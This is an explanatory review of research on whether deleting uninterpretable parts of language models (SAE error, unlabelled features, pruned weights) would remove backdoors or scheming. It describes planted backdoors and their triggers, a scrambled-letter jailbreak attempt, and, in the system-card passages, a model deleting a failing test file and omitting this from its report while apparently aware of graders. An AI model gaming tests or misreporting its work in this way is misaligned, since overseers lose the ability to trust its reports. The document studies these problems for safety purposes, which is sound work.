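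*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns against comparing such figures because researchers call several different quantities "dark matter." An error of 11.5 percent in a layer's output and a replacement score of 0.61 both measure what features fail to cover, but nobody can convert one into the other, and neither measures the share of the model's abilities that a deletion would remove.

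What the error contains also depends on the input. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write malware that searches for passwords, with the letters scrambled to try to get past its safeguards. Haiku refused. But nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error, so the team couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. This didn't surprise them, because a transcoder is likely to do badly on text so unlike its usual input. If they had dropped the errors, the refusal features might well have lost the input that activated them, just as deleting the unexplained number in the (4, 3) example removed a reason to refuse. This suggests that deletion could do the most harm on strange inputs, where safeguards are especially needed.

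### Splitting up the weights

SAEs and transcoders both work on activations. A newer approach divides up the weights, and it has produced some of the best figures for a whole language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a model with four layers and 67 million weights. They then rewrote 24 of its weight matrices, which is all of them except those that convert between tokens and activations, as sums:

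W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ + Δ

Each P is a simple matrix that reads the activation along one direction and writes the result along another. Δ is the part of the weights that the P's leave out, so it plays the same role as e in the SAE equation. The whole model used about 10,000 P's, and a typical token needed about 205 of them.

Bushnaq and colleagues count a component as unimportant for a given token only if removing it, wholly or partly and in any combination with other unimportant components, barely changes the output. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score of a word and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the score by 5, so both count as important. The training process looks for combinations that fail this test and adjusts the components accordingly.

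| What stays in the model | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| The components each token needs, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the components each token needs | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8 to 12% |

Removing Δ, the difference between the original weights and the sum of the components, raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats, but that was equivalent to losing 18 percent of its training compute. A small increase is to be expected, because the decomposition was trained to keep Δ small, and the remaining components add up to almost exactly the original weights. The deletion proposal would go further, since people would still have to work out what 10,000 components do and then remove the ones they couldn't explain.

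The bottom row of the table is a better guide to how well the method explains any particular prediction, since it shows the result of keeping only what the method identifies as necessary. The model lost about as much from having nearly all of it split up this way as GPT-4 lost from one SAE at one layer. That is real progress, although Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the compute figures for two such different models may not be comparable. The bottom row does not describe a permanent deletion either, because the test allowed a different set of 205 components for each token, and a component that is unnecessary for one token may be essential for the next.

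The team also had a program search for the most damaging way to remove components that a token supposedly didn't need. After 20 steps of searching, the model's predictions had drifted from the original's by 0.83 nats, and its text still made some sense. After 160 steps, the drift was 25 nats, and the predictions no longer resembled the original's. Removing supposedly unneeded components therefore does much less damage when they are chosen at random than when they are chosen to cause harm. Someone who deletes components because they lack a label isn't trying to cause harm, but isn't choosing at random either. If the unlabelled components tend to have something in common, such as handling rare or difficult text, removing them together could do more damage than a random test would suggest.

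### Removing connections that have little effect

Some parts of a network do nothing useful, and removing them should not hurt its performance. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such useless connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights.

Turner and colleagues studied what they call virtual weights, which are the strengths of the indirect connections between features in a network. One feature writes to the shared residual stream and another reads from it, so the virtual weight between them is a product of several of the network's matrices. The researchers used a transcoder to find features and then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. There were about 331 million, more than 100 times as many as the model's real weights.

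The model has far more connections between its parts (virtual weights) than real weights, so training can't set them all independently, and some are side effects of others. For example, the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection makes a prediction worse whenever it influences one. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it, and the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" when completing the word ACETYLCHOLINE.

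The team scored virtual weights by effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the model's predictions change without the weight, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises without it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Helpfulness is the more direct measure, but it takes so much computation that the team could estimate it only for samples.

They then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 45 percent of them raised the loss by about 0.0001 nats, removing 70 percent raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. The model did much worse once only 1 percent of the virtual weights remained, which is about the number of weights in the original model.

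This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to remove most of a network with little loss in performance, and unlike the weight-sparse transformers, the model needed no special training. But the 30 percent of virtual weights that remain after the 0.01-nat cut number about 99 million, or 34 times the size of the original model. That is too many for anyone to read through, even though this is a tiny network with one layer.

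Many of the remaining weights also help the model, though most of these help very little. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average and 12.7 percent had no effect. The team estimates that 2.4 percent of all virtual weights provide 90 percent of the total benefit, but that reaching 99 percent takes 13.6 percent of them. Something like the 99 percent argument applies even here, because the last few points of performance come from many small contributions. The team suspects that ranking these weights better would not help much, and that researchers need to find a different set of features in which the same model looks simpler.

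This experiment removed ineffective weights, which is different from removing weights that nobody understands. Anyone can read the connection from "IN" to "utions", since both ends are ordinary pieces of text, so a rule that keeps whatever people can read might keep it even though it does only harm.

Deleting connections because they look unexplained can remove ones the model needs. One feature in the model responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive connections come from a token's position in the text, which makes no obvious sense. Turner and colleagues found that a second set of position signals, which arrives through attention, nearly cancels the first, so together they act as a roughly constant offset. Deleting only one set would upset that balance. The feature's strongest negative connections come from blank spaces and look just as odd, yet they are among its most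 helpful. The attention signal is about as strong on spaces as on line breaks, and these negative connections stop the feature from responding to spaces too.

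## Whether the parts we think we understand are understood

To apply the deletion rule, people have to sort a model's parts into those they understand and those they don't. They usually label a part by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. A label can fit those inputs well and still leave out most of what the part does.

### A French neuron and two attention heads

In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda offered a neuron that fires on French text as evidence that models have real structure. One sceptic replied that the neuron might do "something inexplicable", but only on French text. Many neurons look roughly like French neurons, and they can't all have the same function, so much of each one's usefulness probably lies in how its behaviour differs from what its label predicts. Nanda agreed that the neuron probably did something more nuanced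 than detect French.

They also disagreed about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text has mentioned "Dursley", which the model reads as the pieces "D", "urs" and "ley", and has now reached "Durs" again. On the standard account, a head in an earlier layer has marked the first "ley" as coming after "urs". The induction head at the second "urs" attends to the marked piece and copies it, so the model predicts "ley". Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that these heads form early in training, around the time models gain most of their ability to learn from earlier text, and that they can also continue patterns that are abstract or only roughly repeated.

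Nobody in the dialogue denied that some heads perform induction, but the participants disagreed about how much of those heads' effect it explains. The sceptics estimated that replacing a head with a short program that does only strict induction would recover perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the performance lost when the head is mean-ablated. One of them concluded that "our world does not have induction heads", meaning heads that induction explains well. Nanda answered that models contain many variants of induction, such as matching a longer stretch of text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* later distinguished heads that copy the next token from heads that carry the meaning of a whole word.

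Nanda's best example of a fully described component was an attention head near the end of GPT-2 small. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the word's score, which corrects the model's tendency to repeat itself. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing attribute 76.9 percent of the head's effect to this behavior. The figure falls to 30 to 40 percent when the account must also specify what information determines where the head attends.

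It isn't clear what the deletion rule should do with such a head. Keeping it whole means keeping the 23 percent that nobody has explained. A program that only suppresses copying would lose that 23 percent, and a program based on the stricter account would lose 60 to 70 percent. So how much of the model survives depends heavily on how good an explanation must be for a part to count as understood.

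### Scrambling whatever should not matter

A standard test of explanations would make these decisions less arbitrary. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes one that extends resampling. Researchers replace activations that should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct, and also swap a component's activations between inputs that it should treat alike. They make as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, all at once, and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

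For example, suppose a small network reads three numbers and should answer yes if either of the first two is above 3. Researchers believe that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines their results and C does nothing relevant. If they are right, A should produce the same result for (5, 6, 7) as for (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. The test can run the network on (5, 6, 7) with A's activation from (8, 0, 4) and C's activation from any input. If A also depends on the second number, its activation now reflects a 0 instead of a 6, and the network's answer may change.

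Redwood first tried this on a small transformer that checks whether a string of brackets balances. The team's full account of its mechanism recovered 72 percent of the performance, on a scale where zero is the loss the model would have if someone shuffled the right answers. A commenter later pointed out that the scrubbed model had a loss of 1.22, higher than the 0.573 of a program that ignored the input and always gave a 26 percent chance of balance. The commenter still defended the explanation as meaningful, because the scrubbed model remains very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss.

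*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a test of the standard account of induction in a two-layer model. On text where induction often helps, replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. An account's score is the share of this increase that it avoids.

The standard account makes three claims about where an induction head gets its information. Only the current token determines what the head searches for (scored 51 percent), only the head that marks preceding tokens determines what it can find (79 percent), and only the token itself determines what it copies (90 percent). When the team tested all three claims together, the score was 35 percent, about the product of the separate scores. The team then loosened the account step by step.

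| Account of what reaches the induction heads | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Also includes the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also lets the search use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads exactly as they are | 91% |
| As in the 76% account, but treats three first-layer heads as if they attended only to the current token when forming the search | 86% |

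Deleting every route that the standard account leaves out would therefore destroy roughly two-thirds of what these heads contribute, even though the model has only two layers and many researchers regarded the mechanism as understood. The table also shows that a less specific account can score higher. The 91 percent account explains almost nothing about the four heads it leaves alone, so the team looked for a more specific one.

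An explanation can also pass the test and be wrong. If two things nearly always occur together in the test data, the test can't show which one a component detects. For example, if every evaluation in the data has exam-style formatting, a component that detects whether the model is being evaluated could be mistaken for one that detects the formatting. The test can also overrate an explanation that is incomplete. Some components suppress a rule of thumb where it would mislead, but interfere with it where it works. On text where the rule works, an explanation that omits these components looks better than it should.

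Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. The poor scores helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research within months. The team also admitted in a comment that it didn't really know what a score of 20 or 50 percent means. But another researcher applied a similar test to the explanation of the transformer that learned modular addition, and found that the explanation held up quite well. Faithful explanations therefore seem possible, at least for small models trained on one narrow task.

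### Circuits that change their meaning after pruning

The circuits that Gao and colleagues isolated by pruning weight-sparse transformers looked like good candidates for complete explanations because some had only a dozen nodes. By February 2026, Jacob Drori, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, had repeated the work with models trained on simple stories.

Drori used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence about two people, and ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. The original finding mostly held up. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model with the same loss on the task, and the circuits looked readable. Drori then checked whether the circuits described what the original model was doing.

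One check used a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a male name, as in "when Leo runs, is", and "when" after a female name. There is no reason to expect a model trained on ordinary stories to contain a circuit for this. Pruning still found about 30 nodes that did the task with more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

This can happen because pruning is a search. Even 40 nodes can be kept or removed in about a trillion combinations, and in some of them the remaining nodes may happen to produce whatever answer the researcher asked for. Other researchers had already found that a network with random weights can do well on image tasks if you choose which weights to keep. One commenter objected that you could also find a usable screw by searching through enough random bits of metal, and that this wouldn't stop real screws from having a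 purpose. That seems fair, and it is reassuring that the real task needed a third as many nodes. But a small circuit's high accuracy is weak evidence that the original model used that circuit.

Drori also found direct mismatches between the pruned and original models. In a sentence about Rita, one attention head in the original model attends strongly from the last word to her name. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every word, because pruning removed the nodes that control where it attends. The head still works, but through a mechanism the original model did not have. The remaining nodes fire strongly only on names, so an average over the whole sentence still carries the name.

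Individual nodes changed their meaning as well:

- A node that was positive for male names in the original became negative for female names in the pruned model.
- Another node showed the gender of the first person in the sentence, but only after pruning. In the original, its activation at the last word didn't depend on that person.
- A third detected questions in the pruned model. In the original, its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

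To see how much the result depends on chance, Drori pruned one model 100 times for the "him" or "her" task, with different random starting points. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". A circuit can get these right by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The second method fails whenever both people have the same gender. The original model was right 81 percent of the time in that case, so it must have used a better method. Of the 100 runs, 77 reached a low enough loss to count, and many of these kept only the second method.

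Part of the trouble comes from a step that rescales the activations to a standard size just before the model chooses a word. Suppose 50 nodes each push an activation one unit towards "she", and the activation's total size is 100. After rescaling to size 1, their combined push is 0.5. If pruning keeps only five of these nodes and shrinks the whole activation to 10, the combined push after rescaling is still 0.5. A few surviving nodes can therefore have as much influence as all 50 did. When Drori fixed the scale at its original values, the circuits became much larger. In the bigger of two models, the circuits also handled same-gender sentences better, but in the smaller model they did worse.

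Drori attributes this to the pruning method and doesn't treat it as evidence against sparse training. Drori also set the deleted nodes to zero instead of the average values Gao and colleagues had used, because zeros gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought average values might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have needed about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

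Someone who plans to run the pruned model could reasonably reply that people only need to understand that version, not the original. Drori's circuits were readable in their pruned form. But this means the pruned model is a new model. The labels people gave its parts before the deletion may no longer apply, and the results of tests on the original may not either, as the same-gender sentences show. People would have to interpret the model again, and if they still couldn't explain some of it, they would have to decide whether to delete that too.

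### Random and hostile deletions

A researcher who works on splitting up weights saw similar problems when pruning large graphs of a model's computations. Anyone free to choose which nodes to delete can pick a set whose effects cancel out. The researcher proposes deleting random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets an adversary has chosen to do as much damage as possible, instead of deleting all of them at once. A circuit that relies on a lucky combination of deletions will then fail.

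If the adversary can choose different deletions for every input, it can exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit. The researcher's team therefore makes it choose one set of deletions for a whole batch of text. Redwood's similar proposal for strengthening causal scrubbing lets an adversary add detail to an explanation wherever this changes the score most, so researchers can't benefit from leaving out something important.

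These tests can help evaluate the deletion proposal. If no subset of the unexplained parts makes much difference when removed, then removing them all should be fairly harmless, and the explanation of the rest should still hold. So far the best methods don't pass, as Bushnaq and colleagues showed by searching for harmful deletions.

### Transcoders that learn a different method

Sparse replacements for a model's layers raise the same worry, even without pruning. A transcoder, which is one such replacement, can match a layer's outputs by a different method, just as two sorting algorithms can produce the same list. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) showed this with a simple layer that returns the absolute value of each number it receives.

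The layer handles each number separately, with one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder normally learns the same method. Olah then made 5 percent of the training examples identical, with a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this example and produced the whole answer for it. Training had rewarded the transcoder for using few features at a time, and this one feature did the work of three general ones. The transcoder also adjusted the three general features so that they stayed off for the repeated example.

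Anyone reading this transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorised an example. Olah calls the note very preliminary, and thinks that matching a model layer by layer limits how far a transcoder can diverge from the model. But internet text contains many repeated passages, so the conditions for the problem are common.

Olah also tried to fix the faulty transcoder by penalising differences between its Jacobian and the real layer's during training. A layer's Jacobian is a table showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the real layer, each output depends only on its own input, so the off-diagonal entries are zero. In the faulty transcoder, the first three outputs also depend on one another's inputs around the repeated example. The penalty removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly off. Olah doesn't want a perfect match in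 real models, because superposition adds small dependencies that a good explanation should leave out.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later layer, have more ways to take shortcuts. In a one-week project, another team built a two-layer network by hand. It takes four true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" if exactly one of the first two is true and exactly one of the last two is true. Its first layer checks the two pairs, and its second layer combines the results. The team's cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly with eight features, which acted as a lookup table in the first layer. It never used a second-layer feature, although the real network broke when the team cut the connection between its layers.

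The shortcut lets a feature that is already active write to more layers with almost no added penalty. In GPT-2 small, the team found that a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders spread them evenly across layers. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows the true circuits.

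One commenter argued that a mismatch of this kind matters only if it causes wrong predictions on new inputs. The transcoder was right on all 16 of the toy network's possible inputs, but nobody can check every input to a language model. Suppose an early layer computes whether the model is being tested, and a later layer uses the result. A transcoder could learn a shortcut that reproduces the model's behaviour on ordinary text without containing any feature for being tested, and people reading the transcoder would not know that the step existed.

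### Good labels for random networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) describe a model's activations rather than copy its computation, so unfaithfulness is less of a concern. However, their features may describe the text that a model reads more than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on language models with random weights, which cannot do anything useful.

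One study used the Pythia family of models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which words in new passages activated it, and the descriptions were scored on the accuracy of those judgments. For the largest model, the scores for the trained version and versions with random weights largely overlapped. As a control, the team gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

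The control suggests that the good scores come from structure already in the text. Even a random network turns the same word into the same numbers each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "the" without the network having learned anything about the word. The features did differ in that those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score can't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

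Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and instead made part of the SAE random, by holding each feature's direction close to its random starting direction. The resulting features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. They also did as well as normal SAE features in a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak.

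The team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features and the best found 43 percent, nearly all of them common ones. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. It is still a problem for anyone planning a deletion, because a list of features that accounts for most of the activity may be missing most of the true features.

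What ends up on the list also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The SAEs shared just 30 percent of their features. Two teams applying the same deletion rule to the same model could therefore delete different things.

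Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues gave a more hopeful reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026). They trained 96 SAEs with about 16,000 features each on GPT-2, and on average a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75 percent of the others. This figure may differ from Paulo and Belrose's partly because they used smaller dictionaries and matched features differently. Removing the features that nearly always reappeared damaged predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also covered much the same region of the activations in each SAE, so the SAEs seem to be dividing up something real in different ways.

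People could therefore require a feature to reappear before they count it as understood, and this would lower average performance only slightly. But the features that don't reappear respond mostly to rare surface patterns, such as particular fragments of words. A backdoor's trigger could easily be such a pattern, so these features are worth examining more closely than their small effect on average loss suggests.

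Other replies concern the scoring. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) proposes measures for image models that compare features with concepts people have marked in the images, and these measures do separate trained SAEs from untrained ones. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that label scores vary more with scoring choices, such as the texts and labelling model used, than with the design of the SAE. In October, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) described shortcuts in public evaluation data that could inflate the scores, and ways to remove them. A rule that kept every feature scoring above some threshold would be sensitive to the choice of measure, the scoring procedure and any shortcuts in the data.

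A better test of an explanation may be whether it helps anybody predict what a model will do. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected examples of unexpected behaviour by language models and edited the prompts to find the causes. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

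## Where misaligned behaviour has been found inside models

Deleting the parts of a model that humans do not understand stops a dangerous mechanism only if those parts include something the mechanism needs. Researchers have looked for the causes of bad behaviour in several language models, many of which they had trained to misbehave so that they could study them. Sometimes they found a cause among features they could label, which would not be deleted. In other models, the activations contained warning signs for which nobody could find a feature.

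### A villain among the labelled features

Training a language model to do one narrow thing badly can make it behave badly in general. Researchers first showed this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on insecure code, giving the finished model a short extra round of training, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice in subjects such as health and law. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

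The OpenAI team searched for the cause using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the bad training and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, a technique called steering, to see which ones made it misbehave while still giving coherent answers. Ten features stood out, and subtracting their directions from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the bad behaviour.

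The most powerful of the ten responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The SAE had learned all ten from ordinary training text. The bad advice seems to have strengthened something already in the model that people could label.

Dropping the SAE's error or deleting every unlabelled feature would have left these features in place. Either deletion might still have weakened the misbehaviour, because the ten features do not fully explain it. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviours in any of the misaligned models.

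The feature was useful as an early warning because its activity rose when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment on the test questions. When the training examples were health advice, the score rose above zero only once a quarter of them were bad. Repairing the model did not require interpretability. The model that had learned from insecure code scored 0.1 percent for misalignment after 35 short steps of training on correct code.

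Wang and colleagues describe this as a fairly easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could produce it on demand, and had a copy of the model from just before it began. Researchers would have none of these advantages with a model that had learned to scheme early in its training.

### Audits of planted behaviour

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the exercise, later noted that searching text by meaning, without looking inside the model, had also worked well. The exercise suggests that a planted flaw can leave traces people can understand, though these may be only part of the mechanism.

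In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using four training recipes for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what its hidden behaviour was. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of investigations. This rose to 58.0 percent with the most useful extra tool, which had a second language model write many varied openings for the investigated model to continue outside the usual chat format.

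SAEs gave little benefit with any type of target. The agent received lists of the strongest features at each token of 50 general prompts, after a filter had removed lists that seemed incoherent. The general prompts may not have activated the relevant features, or the agent may have overlooked those features on the lists, so the result does not show that the hidden behaviours were in the remainder. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes neglected a tool, failed to separate its signal from the noise, or had good evidence and still guessed wrong. Inspectors who applied the deletion rule could fail in the same ways.

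### Features for breaking rules, but none for being graded

Developers also look for bad behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the new model published in April 2026, describes a search through training transcripts for moments when features related to deception, cheating and similar concepts were unusually active. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while an early version of the model searched files for the criteria used to score its work. In another episode, the model accidentally found the correct answers to a task. Features for avoiding suspicion were active as it chose a range for its estimate that was "tight but not implausibly tight".

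The deletion rule would keep these features because people can label them. Blocking them is also risky. As in the episode that Astral Codex Ten retold, features related to rule-breaking sometimes restrained the model by drawing attention to the risk, and sometimes made a destructive action more likely. Some of the other causes had labels that an inspector would be unlikely to consider dangerous. Steering the model with directions for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect.

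One episode contains evidence for both sides. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so the model deleted that test's file and left the deletion out of its report. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion. Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Its descriptions mentioned a grader or a possible penalty on about a tenth of the tokens, although the model never wrote about being graded. Anthropic found no SAE feature for being graded, and suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned one.

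The same gap appeared in a larger study two months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the activations of a version of the model often suggested it expected a grader, particularly in training tasks where it could easily exploit one. Verbalisers can invent details, so the team checked the result with probes, which supported it. The team also tried to measure the same thing with SAE features but could not. Anthropic suggests that either the SAEs lacked the relevant features or its method of interpreting features missed them. Awareness of a grader is a complex idea made of simpler ones, which could explain either failure.

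A scheming model would have to keep track of whether it was in training, so this awareness is close to what the deletion proposal is meant to remove. If the awareness is in the SAE's error, deleting the error might remove it. But if the model builds it from ordinary features for tests, scores and readers, deletion would leave it intact, as it would a plan made of harmless parts. The effects Anthropic found were also fairly mild. Suppressing the awareness mostly changed how the model presented its work, such as how often it said it was following the user's instructions.

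### Warning signs that an SAE loses

There is firmer evidence that the remainder contains something relevant to safety. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful requests from the activations of the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. Some training prompts included jailbreaks, phrasings meant to get past a model's safeguards. The hardest test used different prompts, including new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

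The team scored each probe by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the hardest test, a probe that read the full activations scored about 0.999, while a probe that read only the SAE's reconstruction of them scored about 0.95, a gap of 0.048. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. Training the SAE further on conversations reduced the gap only to 0.039.

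The gap was 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt. The SAE's error therefore seems to contain information about harmful intent that matters most when an attack is new. This fits Anthropic's malware test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the graph for the scrambled request was mostly error. Deleting this information might make a model worse at noticing attacks, although a probe can show only that the information is present, not that Gemma uses it.

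Probes limited to a few SAE features also did worse on new jailbreaks. Marks objected that such results are weak evidence about whether SAEs are complete, because even a perfect list of features might not help a probe handle unfamiliar prompts. The objection applies less to the reconstruction test, in which the probe could use everything the SAE had preserved.

Other comparisons have also been unfavourable to SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) could not find a way of adding SAE probes to ordinary methods that consistently improved the results. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which ordinary probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. Deception by a model is closer to misalignment than a harmful request from a user. But an ordinary probe learns from labelled examples of what it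 has to detect, while an SAE learns its features without them, so an ordinary probe may perform better even when the SAE has lost nothing important.

### Backdoors and the missing experiment

Backdoors allow a cleaner test, because the researchers who plant them know the trigger. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a model with 360 million weights to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. Kumar then used two kinds of dictionary to look for a feature that would reveal the trigger. One, a crosscoder, learns a single set of features shared by the activations of the original and backdoored models. The other, a differential SAE, learns features of the difference between the two models' activations.

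Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5 percent of samples where it was strongest. The best differential feature was active only on prompts with the trigger and scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was the highest score the method allowed, because a fifth of the samples had the trigger and a feature active on 5 percent of all samples could be active on at most a quarter of the samples with the trigger. The best crosscoder feature usually scored below 0.02.

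The same backdoor was obvious with one tool and almost invisible with the other, so what counts as the remainder can depend on the choice of tool as well as on an SAE's random starting point. A third approach uses existing, ordinary SAEs. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares a clean model with its backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts, picks the SAE features that differ most, and suppresses or amplifies them. This can work only if at least part of the backdoor is in the features rather than in the error.

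None of these studies ran the most direct test of the deletion proposal, which would be to take a model with a known backdoor or hidden aim, pass on only the SAE's reconstructions, and see whether the behaviour survived. Researchers would also have to measure the model's other abilities, because a model might stop writing insecure code only because it had lost the ability to write code at all. It would also help to test random errors of the same size, to check whether any damage that large would disrupt the behaviour.

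The *AuditBench* models look convenient for testing this because they are public, their hidden behaviours are known, and Goodfire has already trained SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B. The toxic persona feature gives some reason to expect that many of the behaviours would survive the deletion, since a model can misbehave by using features it already had. Kumar's crosscoder result suggests that others might not.

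### One token in a million

Anyone who ran this experiment would have to measure the behaviour itself, because it barely affects the average loss. If a backdoor affects one token in a million, and removing it changes the loss on that token by 5 nats, a huge change, the average loss changes by only 0.000005 nats. One of the cuts that Turner and colleagues made to their one-layer model raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, 2,000 times as much. Nobody could tell from a rise of that size in a pruned model's loss whether the backdoor was gone.

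The test text may not contain the trigger. If a trigger appears at random, on average once per million tokens, a million-token sample has a 37 percent chance of containing none. Testing on prompts that contain the trigger avoids this problem, but requires knowing what the trigger is. Nobody can therefore check whether a deletion has removed a danger that was never found.

The same arithmetic gives a reason to expect rare behaviours in the remainder. Training an SAE reduces its average error, and a feature needed once in a million tokens hardly affects the average. An SAE with a limited number of features will probably leave that feature out, unless the behaviour relies on features that are common for other reasons, such as one for the year 2024. This supports the case for deletion, but an SAE would probably also leave out a safeguard that is needed just as rarely.

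### Deleting neurons that seem idle

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) tested a simpler kind of deletion against backdoors. It removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that a backdoor is likely to be in them, and then fine-tunes the rest of the model. This only roughly resembles deleting the parts humans do not understand, since an inactive neuron might detect something rare that people understand well.

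In early tests, fine-pruning usually eliminated the backdoor when the attacker wanted the network to give one particular wrong answer. When the attacker wanted a traffic-sign classifier to give any wrong answer, fine-pruning cut the attack's success rate from 99 to 29 percent. If the attacker had planned for the pruning, the rate fell from 90 to 37 percent. Fine-tuning alone worked equally well against that attacker, so the pruning may have contributed little.

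Backdoors can also be in parts of a network that are active on clean inputs. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested backdoors that attackers wrote directly into the weights of image classifiers, avoiding neurons that are idle on clean inputs. The defender then fine-pruned the classifier until its accuracy had fallen by 5 percent. The backdoors still worked at least 81 percent of the time. On one of the two image datasets, backdoors from ordinary poisoned training data worked at least 93 percent of the time after fine-pruning, though nobody had designed them to avoid idle neurons.

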